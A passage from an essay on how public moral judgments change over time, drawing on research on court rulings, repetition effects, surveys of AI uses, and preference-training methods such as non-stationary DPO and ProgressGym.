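The survey questions were about what an arrested person would expect and what the Constitution allows, not whether searching a phone is wrong. After the ruling, the second question had a correct answer. People who learned that answer in July 2014 and no longer knew it a year later had forgotten a fact, which doesn't tell us much about their moral views.

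Studies of two other rulings asked people for their own opinions. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a summary by the researchers in Behavioral Scientist, describes a study that followed the same 1,063 people from March 2015 until four weeks after the ruling that guaranteed same-sex couples the right to marry. Their opinions of same-sex marriage didn't shift, but they came to believe that more Americans supported it.

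In 2022, the Court took away the constitutional right to abortion. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2024) again found no direct effect on personal opinions. This time, people came to believe public support for abortion was higher than they had thought, probably because the news showed so much opposition to the ruling. The change was about half as large as after the marriage ruling. The abortion study helps fill a gap in the Riley study, which tested only a ruling that extended rights. Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that the public might respond differently to a ruling that takes rights away.

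Another ruling divided people for a while. Five days after Riley, the Court decided in Hobby Lobby that some companies could refuse on religious grounds to cover birth control in employees' health insurance. Kugler and Strahilevitz had also asked people about such an exemption. Average support barely moved, but liberals and conservatives were further apart just after the ruling than before it. A year later, the gap was back to its earlier size.

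There is some evidence that a change in the law can have a lasting effect on attitudes. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed their own laws allowing same-sex marriage. These laws may have changed attitudes, but states where attitudes were already changing fast were probably also more likely to pass them.

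### Data on what other people think

In *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Florida Law Review, 2025), Jacobi and Jaeger also found little sign that legal precedent shapes people's views of privacy, but information about other people's views had a strong effect.

Slides that Jacobi and Jaeger presented in January 2024, while the work was in progress, describe both parts of the research. In the first, 118 American adults rated how intrusive 20 police methods were, from 0 to 100, including 15 methods from a 1993 survey. Ratings in the two surveys were closely related (a correlation of 0.77), but the average rose from about 59 to 69. The rating for police inspection of bank records rose from 72 to 86 in 2023, even though courts had approved the practice long before either survey. A rise of ten points in thirty years is slow by a developer's standards, and part of it may reflect differences between the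 two groups of respondents.

The one clear exception to the rise was the rating for questioning someone on a public sidewalk for ten minutes, which fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that the Supreme Court's approval of brief street stops may have influenced people, or that people may have grown used to the stops themselves. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Court approved such stops in 1968, 25 years before the first survey.

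In the second part, the same 118 participants read eight scenarios in which police obtained information stored by some new technology. Before rating how clearly people could expect privacy, they learned what share of the public considered that expectation reasonable. The share was 23%, 51%, 74% or 89%, given either as a number or in words such as "a supermajority". Participants expected more privacy when they read that a majority did, but whether the majority was 51% or 89% made no detectable difference. They seem to have cared mainly about which side was larger, though we can't tell from only four shares whether the change comes exactly at one half or somewhere below it.

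This result seems to conflict with the Riley study, but the two measured the effect at different times. Jacobi and Jaeger asked for ratings right after people read the data. Similarly, at the end of their later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told respondents about the Riley ruling and repeated the phone questions. Among those who hadn't known about the ruling, the average expectation of privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67. That is about twice the rise among people who had heard about it in the news the week before, and that smaller rise was gone within a year. Nobody seems to have surveyed Jacobi and Jaeger's participants again a year later, so the effect they found may be just as brief.

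There is good reason to use data on what society thinks when judging whether society considers an expectation reasonable, but the same data is weaker evidence about whether an act is wrong. Even so, such data can briefly influence personal opinions. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that in a controlled experiment, people became more supportive of same-sex marriage when they read that a favorable ruling was likely. After the real ruling, the researchers found a change only in what people believed others thought.

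The immediate effect is enough to cause trouble for a developer collecting labels. Suppose 51% of the first labelers to judge a new kind of request call it unacceptable, and the labeling website shows this figure to later labelers. They may lean the same way, making a near tie look like a firm majority. The developer could prevent this by hiding other people's answers until each labeler has given their own.

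Riley is a less reassuring guide to how people respond to a widely used model, because the ruling was in the news for only a few days and most people never had to think about it again. A chatbot that refuses a request does so every time, which keeps reminding its users of the restriction. To find out how repetition affects a judgment, researchers have to repeat something deliberately.

### Headlines by text message

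Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, studied repeated headlines about corporate misconduct. For 15 days, they texted American adults five headlines a day, one every two hours from late morning to evening. Participants rated how interesting each headline was, which gave them a reason to read it. Eight headlines described invented wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and each appeared between one and 15 times. True stories filled the remaining slots.

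On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated the eight invented headlines along with eight they had never seen. The researchers had rotated the headlines so that those repeated for some people were new to others. The content of the headlines therefore can't explain the results.

Participants rated how unethical each wrong was on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeated wrongs averaged 79.40 and new ones 80.85. The standardized effect size was 0.12, meaning that the average difference between a person's ratings of new and repeated wrongs was 12% of the standard deviation of that difference across people. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of people judged the repeated wrongs more leniently and 45% more harshly. The effect was about twice as large in earlier laboratory experiments that repeated similar headlines only minutes apart.

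More repetition had more effect, but each further viewing added less. The researchers' best-fitting formula was

change in rating = -0.80 × ln(number of viewings)

so each doubling of the number of viewings lowered the rating by about 0.55 points. Sixteen viewings would lower it by 2.2 points compared with one. If the formula held indefinitely, a wrong that people first rated 81 would drop to the middle of the scale after roughly 50 quadrillion viewings. Pillai and colleagues accordingly think repetition makes a wrong seem a little less wrong, and is unlikely to make it seem right.

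The researchers' main explanation is that people get less angry each time they read about the same wrong, and use their anger to judge how bad it is. Participants also rated how angry each headline made them, and the drop in anger accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the effect. Repeated wrongs also seemed less unusual, which accounted for about a sixth. This kind of analysis can't prove causation, since people might feel less angry because they have come to see the act as less wrong.

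*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) provides stronger support. Across seven experiments, 3,301 participants judged many kinds of wrongdoing less harshly when they had read the same description before. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason, not emotion.

Repetition also made the invented headlines seem truer, raising their average truth rating from 47 to 51. People condemned the acts slightly less even though they were slightly more convinced that the acts had happened, which might be expected to have the opposite effect.

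### Repeating the experiment

Several later experiments found the same softening. *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), by an independent team, tested flattering stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented". Participants saw half of the stereotypes for two seconds each, then rated all of them for how wrong it would be to apply them to a new member of the group. The evidence was fairly weak, because only 90 people gave moral ratings.

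Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, used a more realistic kind of repetition, in which the same story reaches people from several news outlets or individuals. Hearing a story again dulls people's feelings about it, but Brady and Effron reasoned that hearing it from many sources also suggests that the act is notorious, which could make it seem worse. Repetition reduced condemnation in three of their five experiments, which had 3,939 participants in total. The paper's online supplement gives the figures for two of those three.

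| Experiment | People | Form of repetition | Drop in rating (0 to 100) | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | Text messages over 15 days | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | 90 | One earlier viewing of two seconds | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| Brady and Effron's supplement, first experiment | 1,003 | Headlines from different news outlets | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Brady and Effron's supplement, second experiment | 807 | Posts by different social media users | 3.1 | 0.15 |

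In another of the five experiments, Brady and Effron showed people that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer made their judgments milder. This fits Jacobi and Jaeger's finding that people respond to what they think others believe. The effect of a scandal on public judgment may therefore depend on whether people see only the story or also the public's anger about it.

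All of these effects are small. If a survey on sexual deepfakes found milder judgments after months of news coverage, repetition could explain a shift of one to three points on a 100-point scale, but a shift of ten points would probably need another explanation. The texting experiment also doesn't establish how long the softening lasts, since participants gave their ratings about a day after the last message. Nobody in these experiments knew the victims, and someone whose classmate appears in a sexual deepfake may well not become less angry with each new report.

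### Whether a model should follow the softening

A developer that retrained its model whenever moral judgments softened would sometimes be responding only to repetition. The people who got 15 texts about a cosmetics company learned nothing new about the company, the animals or the harm after the first text. In the terms Keswani's team used for the kidney choices, this softening looks arbitrary rather than legitimate.

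As an act becomes more common, people read about it more often and judge it less harshly. A model trained on those judgments would, perversely, grow more lenient about the act because it had become common, even as the number of victims rose.

Labelers may likewise judge requests less harshly as they see more of them. If the formula from the texting experiment applied to them, someone who had read 500 requests to undress somebody in a photograph would rate the last one about five points less wrong than the first. This is a guess, since the experiment repeated identical headlines and stopped at 16 viewings. Five points would matter mainly in borderline cases. A developer can check for this by recording how many similar requests each labeler has seen and comparing experienced labelers' answers with newcomers'.

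Someone could object that the first judgment is the faulty one, because people who have just read about an outrage may be too angry to judge it well and may answer more accurately once they have calmed down. There is evidence that public reactions to news can be excessive. *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes eight studies in which a story's popularity on social media made a threat to society seem greater and increased people's outrage. New technologies seem likely to set off similar reactions, so a developer that collected judgments in the first week of a scandal might train its model on an overreaction.

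Effron's experiment on reason and emotion is relevant to this objection but doesn't settle it. The effect of repetition disappeared when people reasoned, but that could have happened in two ways. They might have judged new wrongs as mildly as other people judge familiar ones, which would suggest that the first reaction is exaggerated. Or they might have judged familiar wrongs as harshly as others judge new ones, which would suggest that repetition had made people too lenient. To tell which, the developer would need to compare the ratings themselves, not only the gap between them.

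Even if first reactions are too strong, repetition is a poor way to correct them. Someone who had thought the matter through should reach the same verdict after four text messages as after 16, but ratings in the experiment kept falling as the number of messages grew. Judgments also softened for acts as plainly wrong as slapping a baby for crying, where a harsh first judgment hardly seems like an overreaction.

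A developer could get calmer judgments, without dulling people's reactions through repetition, by describing an act once and asking for a verdict two weeks later. An experiment could compare these verdicts with those of people who answered immediately and people who reread the description every day for two weeks. If waiting alone made judgments milder, the developer would have a reason to let a scandal pass before collecting labels. If only the daily readers judged more mildly, the developer should rely on people who were new to the question.

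## Uses of AI surveyed more than once, and opposition held as moral conviction

For some everyday uses of AI, researchers have asked the public the same questions twice. In 2022–23, more than 4,000 people in Britain rated how beneficial and how concerning they found various uses, 17 in all, for the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). Both are British research institutes that study AI. In October and November 2024, another 3,513 people rated eight uses, six of them repeated from the first survey. Most of the figures below come from the report on the second survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*

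| Use of AI | Saw it as beneficial | Found it concerning | Balance of benefit and concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | Little change, 86% in 2024 | Rose | Benefit ahead, but by less |
| Facial recognition in policing | Rose slightly, to 91% | Rose, to 39% | Benefit ahead, but by slightly less |
| Predicting whether someone will repay a loan | Little change | Rose | Benefit ahead, but by less |
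| Robotic care assistants | Little change, 55% in 2024 | Rose, to 58% | Concern overtook benefit |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | Little change, 47% in 2024 | Rose from 44% to 59% | Concern ahead in 2024 |
| Driverless cars | Little change, 45% in 2024 | Rose from 72% to 75% | Concern ahead, and by more |

The rise for driverless cars may be due to chance, which could produce a difference of two or three points between samples of this size. That is probably why *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*, published by NatCen, whose panel supplied the second sample, counts only five increases.

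The first sample covered England, Scotland and Wales, and the second added Northern Ireland, which supplied about 4% of respondents. Adding Northern Ireland can't explain the 15-point rise in concern about AI in welfare. Even if everyone there had been concerned and opinion elsewhere had stayed at 44%, the UK figure would have been only about 46%. Other differences are harder to rule out. In the first survey, each person saw only some of the 17 uses, while everyone in the second saw all eight, including mental health chatbots, which worried most people. The institute says the comparison indicates trends but is not conclusive.

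If the rise for welfare is real, it was more than twice as fast as the change in Australians' approval of donor sperm for lesbian women, and it turned a minority into a majority within about two years. But only 18% of respondents in 2024 had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, compared with 93% for driverless cars. Many people probably formed their view as they answered, and such views may change easily with the general mood about AI.

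Two surveys also can't distinguish a trend from a blip like the one-year jump in acceptance of animal cloning. There were still only two waves when the institute's researcher Roshni Modhvadia presented the series around October 2025, in *How do people feel about AI?*

The way pollsters ask a question can matter as much as the year they ask it. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a separate repeated survey, people chose between two uses of AI. They were averse to using it to assess whether someone would repay a loan, although benefit outweighed concern for that use in both of the institutes' surveys. A use that seems reasonable on its own can seem unattractive beside cancer detection. The comparisons that developers collect will also depend on which options they put side by side.

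### Concern compared with condemnation

People can be concerned about a use of AI without judging it wrong. In 2024, 91% of people saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial and 39% found it concerning, so at least 30% held both views. Concerns about AI in welfare decisions were mostly practical. Sixty percent of people worried that officials would rely too heavily on the technology, and the same share worried that it would overlook individual circumstances.

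The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. In 2024, 65% also said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal against AI decisions. Someone who thought it wrong in itself for a computer to decide welfare claims would have little reason to give either answer, unless the law they had in mind was a ban. A developer that interpreted rising concern as rising condemnation would therefore train its model to refuse tasks that many people want done under better rules.

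Views on explaining AI decisions, which are closer to a moral principle, hardly changed. In 2024, 62% said an AI decision that affects people should always come with an explanation, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. The Ada Lovelace Institute found much the same in the first survey. People's standard for how AI should make decisions seems to have been steadier than their worry about particular uses, though two surveys are thin evidence for this too.

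### Opposition that no benefit would change

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues investigated whether people who reject a use of AI outright do so out of moral conviction, meaning that they see the use as wrong and say their view wouldn't change even if its consequences did. The researchers first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, and the sharpest increase came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

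Headlines reveal how journalists write about AI, so the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses. They looked for three signs of moral conviction among people who opposed a use:

- They would prohibit it however great the benefits and however small the risks.
- They consider a small amount of it as wrong as a large amount.
- They would consider it wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

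Opposition ranged from 6% to 44% of people, depending on the use, and most opponents showed these signs. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, however, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for chatbots, the fourth use.

Since most people didn't oppose any of these uses, moral conviction is more useful for estimating how far opposition could fall than for predicting the majority view. Suppose 44% oppose a use, and 60% of those opponents do so out of moral conviction. If they never change their minds and everyone else comes to accept the use, opposition will fall to about 26% and stay there. Opposition could also rise, because people who accept a use may do so without much conviction.

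### Why a stated conviction may not last

People who say that no benefit would change their minds are predicting their own reaction to a situation they have not faced. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) makes this objection to an earlier study of GM food that used the same kind of question. That study, *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, found that 64% of Americans opposed GM food and that 71% of the opponents would prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. But *No Absolutism Here* reanalyzed the data and found that among these supposedly absolute opponents, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgments as disgust did.

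Absolute opponents may therefore care about consequences. Someone convinced that GM food is dangerous may tick "no matter how great the benefits" without seriously imagining a safe version. If so, their answer reflects how sure they are of the danger, and it could change if they stopped believing GM food is dangerous.

The measure also seems less steady than the opposition it is meant to explain. Figures in slides from a later study, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), put total opposition among Americans at 65%, almost the same as before. Yet about 82% of opponents chose the absolute answer, roughly ten points more than in the earlier study. The samples and perhaps the question format differed, so this need not mean that anyone's conviction had grown.

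Inbar and colleagues also report that moral counterarguments can reduce opposition to GM food. Luttrell and Togans describe a similar experiment, in which people with more moralized attitudes were better at resisting practical arguments but no better at resisting moral ones. A person can truthfully say that no benefit would change their mind and still change it after hearing that a ban would be unfair to someone.

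Researchers can ask about principles instead of predictions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures opposition to autonomous weapons by agreement with three statements, such as that these weapons are morally unacceptable. But someone might agree because they expect the weapons to kill civilians by mistake, and then their view could depend on how well the weapons work.

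*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* provides the best evidence that convictions about AI last. The researchers brought back participants from two earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The longer gap exceeds the sixteen months over which a developer relied on its snapshot in the earlier example. But the task measured participants' own use of AI, and someone may keep avoiding AI out of habit after they stop thinking it wrong for others. Testing whether the convictions lasted would require comparing answers to the original questions on both occasions.

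### How much steadier moral attitudes are

Luttrell and Togans surveyed 1,395 people twice, though not about AI. Their five studies covered 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control, same-sex marriage and Donald Trump. Participants gave their attitudes and said how far these rested on their moral beliefs, then gave their attitudes again between two days and two months later.

The more people saw their attitude as a moral matter, the better their first answer predicted their second. Stability was 0.85 for strongly moralized attitudes and 0.73 for weakly moralized ones, where 1 means that differences between people persist in full. For example, if two people start two points above the average on a seven-point scale, the one with the strongly moralized attitude would be about 1.7 points above it the next time, and the one with the weakly moralized attitude about 1.5.

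This difference is small, and its size varied by topic. The pattern reversed for coffee and recycling, although the recycling result is unreliable because almost everyone favored recycling. The difference depended on whether the person answering saw the topic as moral, not on whether people in general did. So a developer can't assume that answers will be stable because a topic sounds moral. It would have to ask each labeler how much their answer rests on moral beliefs, and even then it would learn only a little about which answers will last.

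Luttrell and Togans suspect the difference could be larger for unfamiliar issues. People already had firm opinions on most of the 19 topics, so moralization could add little stability. On a new issue, most people may have only a weak opinion unless they see it as moral from the start. If so, moral conviction would be especially useful for predicting which judgments about AI last, but nobody seems to have tested this on a new AI harm.

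Phillips (2025), in *How Emotions and Moral Values Shape the Stability of our Attitude*, describes contrary evidence from an analysis of more than 15 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines by 1.7 million people. Overall, people who used moral language switched more often between supporting and opposing the vaccines from one tweet to the next. Language about protecting others or group loyalty went with steadier views, while language about fairness, authority, purity or liberty went with less steady ones.

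The two results may be compatible, because using moral words is different from saying that one's own attitude is moral. Someone undecided about vaccines might write about fairness while weighing both sides. Any error in classifying a tweet as for or against vaccines would also look like a change of mind. Luttrell and Togans's method measures more directly whether a person's conviction lasts, but the tweet results are a good reason not to infer lasting opposition from the moral language in headlines.

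### Predicting reactions to a new act

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests one way for developers to predict how people will judge an act before anyone has asked them. A statistical model with a single score for each person's general tendency to moralize AI fitted the survey answers better than models with separate attitudes to each use. People who condemn AI art are therefore more likely to condemn AI companions too, and probably future uses of AI as well.

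The researchers interpret this as a sign that people have a moral intuition about AI first and find reasons for it later, but the statistical result doesn't establish that. Someone who has carefully concluded that AI companies exploit artists, or that AI will put people out of work, might also oppose many uses, and their answers would fit a single score just as well.

A second approach is to ask people about particular acts. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each judge 12 of 100 uses and treatments of AI. Participants ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for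 thanking an AI assistant.

For each of the 100 items, the researchers fitted a formula to the other 99 and used it to predict the average rating of the one left out. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in these averages, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. For personal uses, the fitted formula was

acceptability = 3.90 - 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit - 1.16 × dishonesty - 1.59 × unnaturalness - 0.11 × reduced accountability

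where each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it.

Suppose 30% of people call an AI-made voice message from a dead relative risky, 60% beneficial, 30% dishonest, 70% unnatural and 10% a threat to accountability. The formula gives about 3.7, slightly on the unacceptable side of the midpoint. If only 40% later call the message unnatural, the prediction rises to 4.2, on the acceptable side. The forecast therefore becomes outdated when perceptions change, and the developer still has to survey people about the five qualities or guess their answers.

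The figure of 91.4% probably overstates how well the method works, because the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability. Someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" for that reason alone. To remove this influence, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, giving both sides equal weight. The qualities then predicted a still substantial 46.6% of the variation. However, the two sides agreed only weakly about which uses were beneficial (a correlation of 0.20), and benefit has the largest weight in the formula for personal uses.

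The method is also untested on the acts that matter most to this question. The researchers dropped items whose main moral problem would exist without AI, and their list contains no sexual deepfakes. None of the five qualities directly concerns consent or a victim. The formula implies that an honest label makes a fake more acceptable by making it less dishonest, but in Kugler and Pace's survey, labels did not soften Americans' judgments of sexual deepfakes.

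One approach finds a general attitude to AI and the other finds large differences between uses, and they can both be right. A general tendency to moralize AI helps predict who will object, and the five qualities help predict what they will object to. Neither is enough to predict one person's verdict on one act. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

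When a developer asks labelers about a new act, some will condemn it because AI is involved, and others because of what it does to people. The developer could separate these reasons by asking a second group about the same act done without AI, such as an impersonator recording the dead relative's message. If the two groups object equally, people's view of the act is less likely to shift with their view of AI.

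### When opinion hardens before experience

Most participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study had little or no experience of most of the uses they rated, yet many of their judgments were harsh. Using a robot to manage childbirth, for example, averaged 1.75 for acceptability and 1.2 for experience, on a scale where 1 is the least experience. People with more experience of a use tended to accept it more, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organizations.

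Eriksson and colleagues see a possible feedback loop in which people try the uses they find acceptable, come to accept them more, and rarely try the rest. Part of the link between experience and acceptance must come from people choosing what to try. That may be why the link is weaker for organizations' uses, which people often don't choose. But if experience does change minds, it is least likely to change the minds of people who already condemn a use, because they rarely try it.

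Moral conviction could strengthen this loop. Luttrell and Togans point out that people with moralized attitudes are less tolerant of those who disagree, and may hear mostly from those who share their view. They may also avoid information that challenges it. A judgment formed in the weeks after a product's launch could then last for years without being well informed. A developer that repeated its survey would find no change and might conclude that people had made up their minds after considering the matter.

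A trained model could add to the problem. If it refuses a use because most people condemned it early on, fewer people will find out whether their fears were justified. Elderly people, for example, could miss out on a helpful care robot because of the public's first impression.

Moral views that harden early are less worrying when the act has an unwilling victim. People can have good reason to condemn sexual deepfakes without having made or appeared in one, and waiting for the public to gain experience would mean more people being hurt. Americans have likewise condemned human cloning for 25 years without anyone trying it, and their lack of experience is not a good reason to try it.

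Developers could ask people at the outset what would change their minds, to separate objections that later evidence might answer from those it couldn't. With IVF, for example, healthy births could answer the fear of birth defects but not the objection to discarding embryos. People may be wrong about what would change their minds, but developers would still learn from their answers which facts to watch for and whom to ask again once those facts are known.

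## Training methods that give recent judgments more weight

A developer that asks people again has to decide how much weight to give their old answers. In ordinary training, a comparison from two years ago counts as much as one from last week. Researchers have proposed giving recent answers more weight, forecasting future ones, and asking people again once they have seen the outcomes. These methods help only if the developer knows something about why the judgments changed, and the kidney study found that choices alone don't show this.

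### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO for data collected over a long period, which they call non-stationary DPO. They start by letting the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A, t) - r(B, t))))

A refusal to digitally undress a colleague in a photograph can then score differently in January and June. The ordinary formula treats any disagreement between the two months' labels as noise.

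The developer wants the scores that hold now, but most of the labels are older. Son and colleagues don't try to work out how the scores moved in between. They fit the current scores to all of the comparisons and make the old ones count less. The model is trained to make this total as small as possible:

loss = -Σ γ^(T - t - 1) × ln(1/(1 + exp(-h)))

The sum runs over all comparisons. T is the present, t is the time step in which someone made the comparison, and h measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one since training began:

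h = β × [ln(new/old probability of the chosen response) - ln(new/old probability of the rejected response)]

This is ordinary DPO except for the factor γ^(T - t - 1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step further back in time multiplies the weight by γ. If γ is 0.95 per month, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 months and has a weight of about 0.29 (0.95^24) after two years.

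Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels every month for two years. For the first 18 months, 60% of labelers prefer that the model refuse a certain borderline request, and in the last six months 45% do. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of ideal training, with β at 0.1 and a model that initially refuses half the time. The last column shows how many months of equally weighted labels would average out noise as well as the weighting in that row.

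| Monthly discount factor | Weight of a two-year-old comparison | Weighted share preferring refusal | Trained model's refusal rate | Effective months of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 56% | 93% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 54% | 85% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 52% | 72% | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 49% | 39% | 9 |

A model trained only on the last six months would refuse 12% of the time, so even a factor of 0.8 leaves the model well behind current opinion. That factor also discards more than half of the useful data. The choice between 0.9 and 0.8 determines whether the model usually refuses. The developer can't make that choice from the labels alone and has to judge whether the last six months are the start of a lasting change.

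Son and colleagues derive a discount factor for a simplified kind of model. The factor depends on the most that preferences could have changed over the whole period, which they assume the developer knows. A developer could try to estimate this figure from repeated surveys, after allowing for the reversals that would also appear if people were retested within days. Drift also weakens the method's guarantee, which is an upper limit on the model's shortfall. For a given amount of drift, this limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for methods that can assume fixed preferences.

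### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes in preferences, not on people who had changed their minds. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 on three kinds of data, each spread over 100 time steps.

The first dataset used answers from different countries to survey questions about global issues. Early labels matched American opinion, later ones moved gradually towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the last third fully matched opinion in that country. In the second dataset, one preference model supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied the rest. The third used requests from a collection about harmlessness. Its labels favored the more helpful response early on and the safer response later, and the change was either sudden or gradual.

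The researchers then checked how often each trained model favored the response that the newest labels would favor. In the test with countries, non-stationary DPO did so more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage grew to as much as 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped and the change was recent, because ordinary DPO had mostly learned the old preferences. When preferences had not changed, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the connection between time and preferences, made no meaningful difference.

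These gains show that the method can recover a recent change when the newest labels are correct by definition. In the third dataset, the labels moved from helpfulness to safety, which many people would call an improvement. If Son and colleagues had reversed the order, the same method would have moved the model away from safety and still scored as a success.

Newer evidence from real people includes the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which models of the participants with the least stable judgments went out of date. This gives developers a reason to try giving older moral judgments less weight. But the effect was modest, and developers could easily lose as much accuracy as they gain by discarding useful data.

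### Fashion, noise and new labelers

Discounting makes a model respond faster to every change in opinion, including changes a developer would rather ignore. Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2018 on Gallup's yearly polls about cloning animals, with a monthly discount factor of 0.95. The newest poll would have carried about 46% of the total weight, compared with about 6% if every poll since 2001 had counted equally. Acceptance jumped that year and fell back the next. The majority still called animal cloning wrong, so the jump would have done little harm. On a question that divided people evenly, the same jump could have reversed the model's behavior for as long as the model stayed in use.

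Discounting older labels would also strengthen the effect of constant news coverage, because the newest labels would be the most softened by repetition and would count the most.

A change of labelers can also look like a change of opinion. Son and colleagues list changes in who is asked among the causes of drift. For a developer that wants to follow public opinion, such a change is often a fault in the data. If a data company replaced a mixed team with one of mostly young men, labels on sexual deepfakes would probably become more lenient, and discounting would gradually remove the mixed team's answers. The developer can guard against this by recording who the labelers are and weighting each month's answers to match the same population before discounting.

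Discounting older labels also doesn't account for changes in moral judgment after a model's release. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will interact with a model fitted to past preferences. If the model stays in use for a year, even its newest labels will be more than a year old by the end.

### Learning from nine centuries of text

Discounting older judgments can at best make a model match current ones. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want to train models that can keep up with future moral change. They worry that AI systems trained on today's judgments will reinforce today's moral mistakes among their users.

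ProgressGym studies moral change using 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022. It trains Llama 3 models of two sizes on the text from each century, producing 18 models that stand in for people from the 13th century to the 21st. Each model's answers to 5,104 questions were converted into 19 numbers that describe, for example, how strongly it objected to deception or valued loyalty. Two models count as similar if their numbers are in similar proportions.

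A training method moves through the centuries one at a time and faces one of three tasks:

- **Following:** It receives the moral choices of each century's stand-in and has to make an AI model match them.
- **Predicting:** It receives the same choices, but the AI model scores higher if it resembles the stand-ins for later centuries.
- **Co-evolving:** The AI model also influences the stand-in, which the researchers train on the AI's answers as well as on those of the next century. The score depends on how closely the resulting stand-in resembles those of later centuries.

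The simplest method retrains the AI model on each century's choices as they arrive. The alternatives forecast future choices and train on the forecast. One forecasts a century ahead with a simple formula, and another forecasts two centuries ahead with a more complex one. The scores in the table come from runs in which the researchers used DPO and, for the first two tasks, built each century's model on the previous one.

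| Method | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Co-evolving (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current choices | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting gave no advantage on the task designed to reward it. It helped somewhat on the co-evolving task, but retraining on current choices with RLHF scored 38.6, almost as high as forecasting. With RLHF, the two-century forecast beat retraining on both of the other tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the forecast did better because it was more stable, since some of the other combinations damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. They call all the results exploratory.

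The scores are also hard to interpret because the models standing in for the nine centuries gave similar answers on basic moral concerns such as harm and fairness. Qiu and colleagues think this may be because such concerns have been fairly stable, but they also concede that the models reflect historical values only to a limited degree. An AI model that never changed might therefore have scored well too, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

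The stand-ins might resemble modern people because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the researchers trained it on historical text. Another language model had also cleaned up the historical documents and translated them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" the king is often considered to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. More than 99% of the documents were in English, so the project covers at most the history of one part of the world.

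### Whether moral change can be extrapolated

The main difficulty with forecasting is that trends end, and better stand-ins wouldn't change that. In Qiu and colleagues' texts, the emphasis on religion peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. Someone extrapolating from the rise between the 15th and 16th centuries would have expected it to keep growing. Forecasts over shorter periods can fail in the same way. Americans' acceptance of cloning, for example, rose and then fell for both animals and humans.

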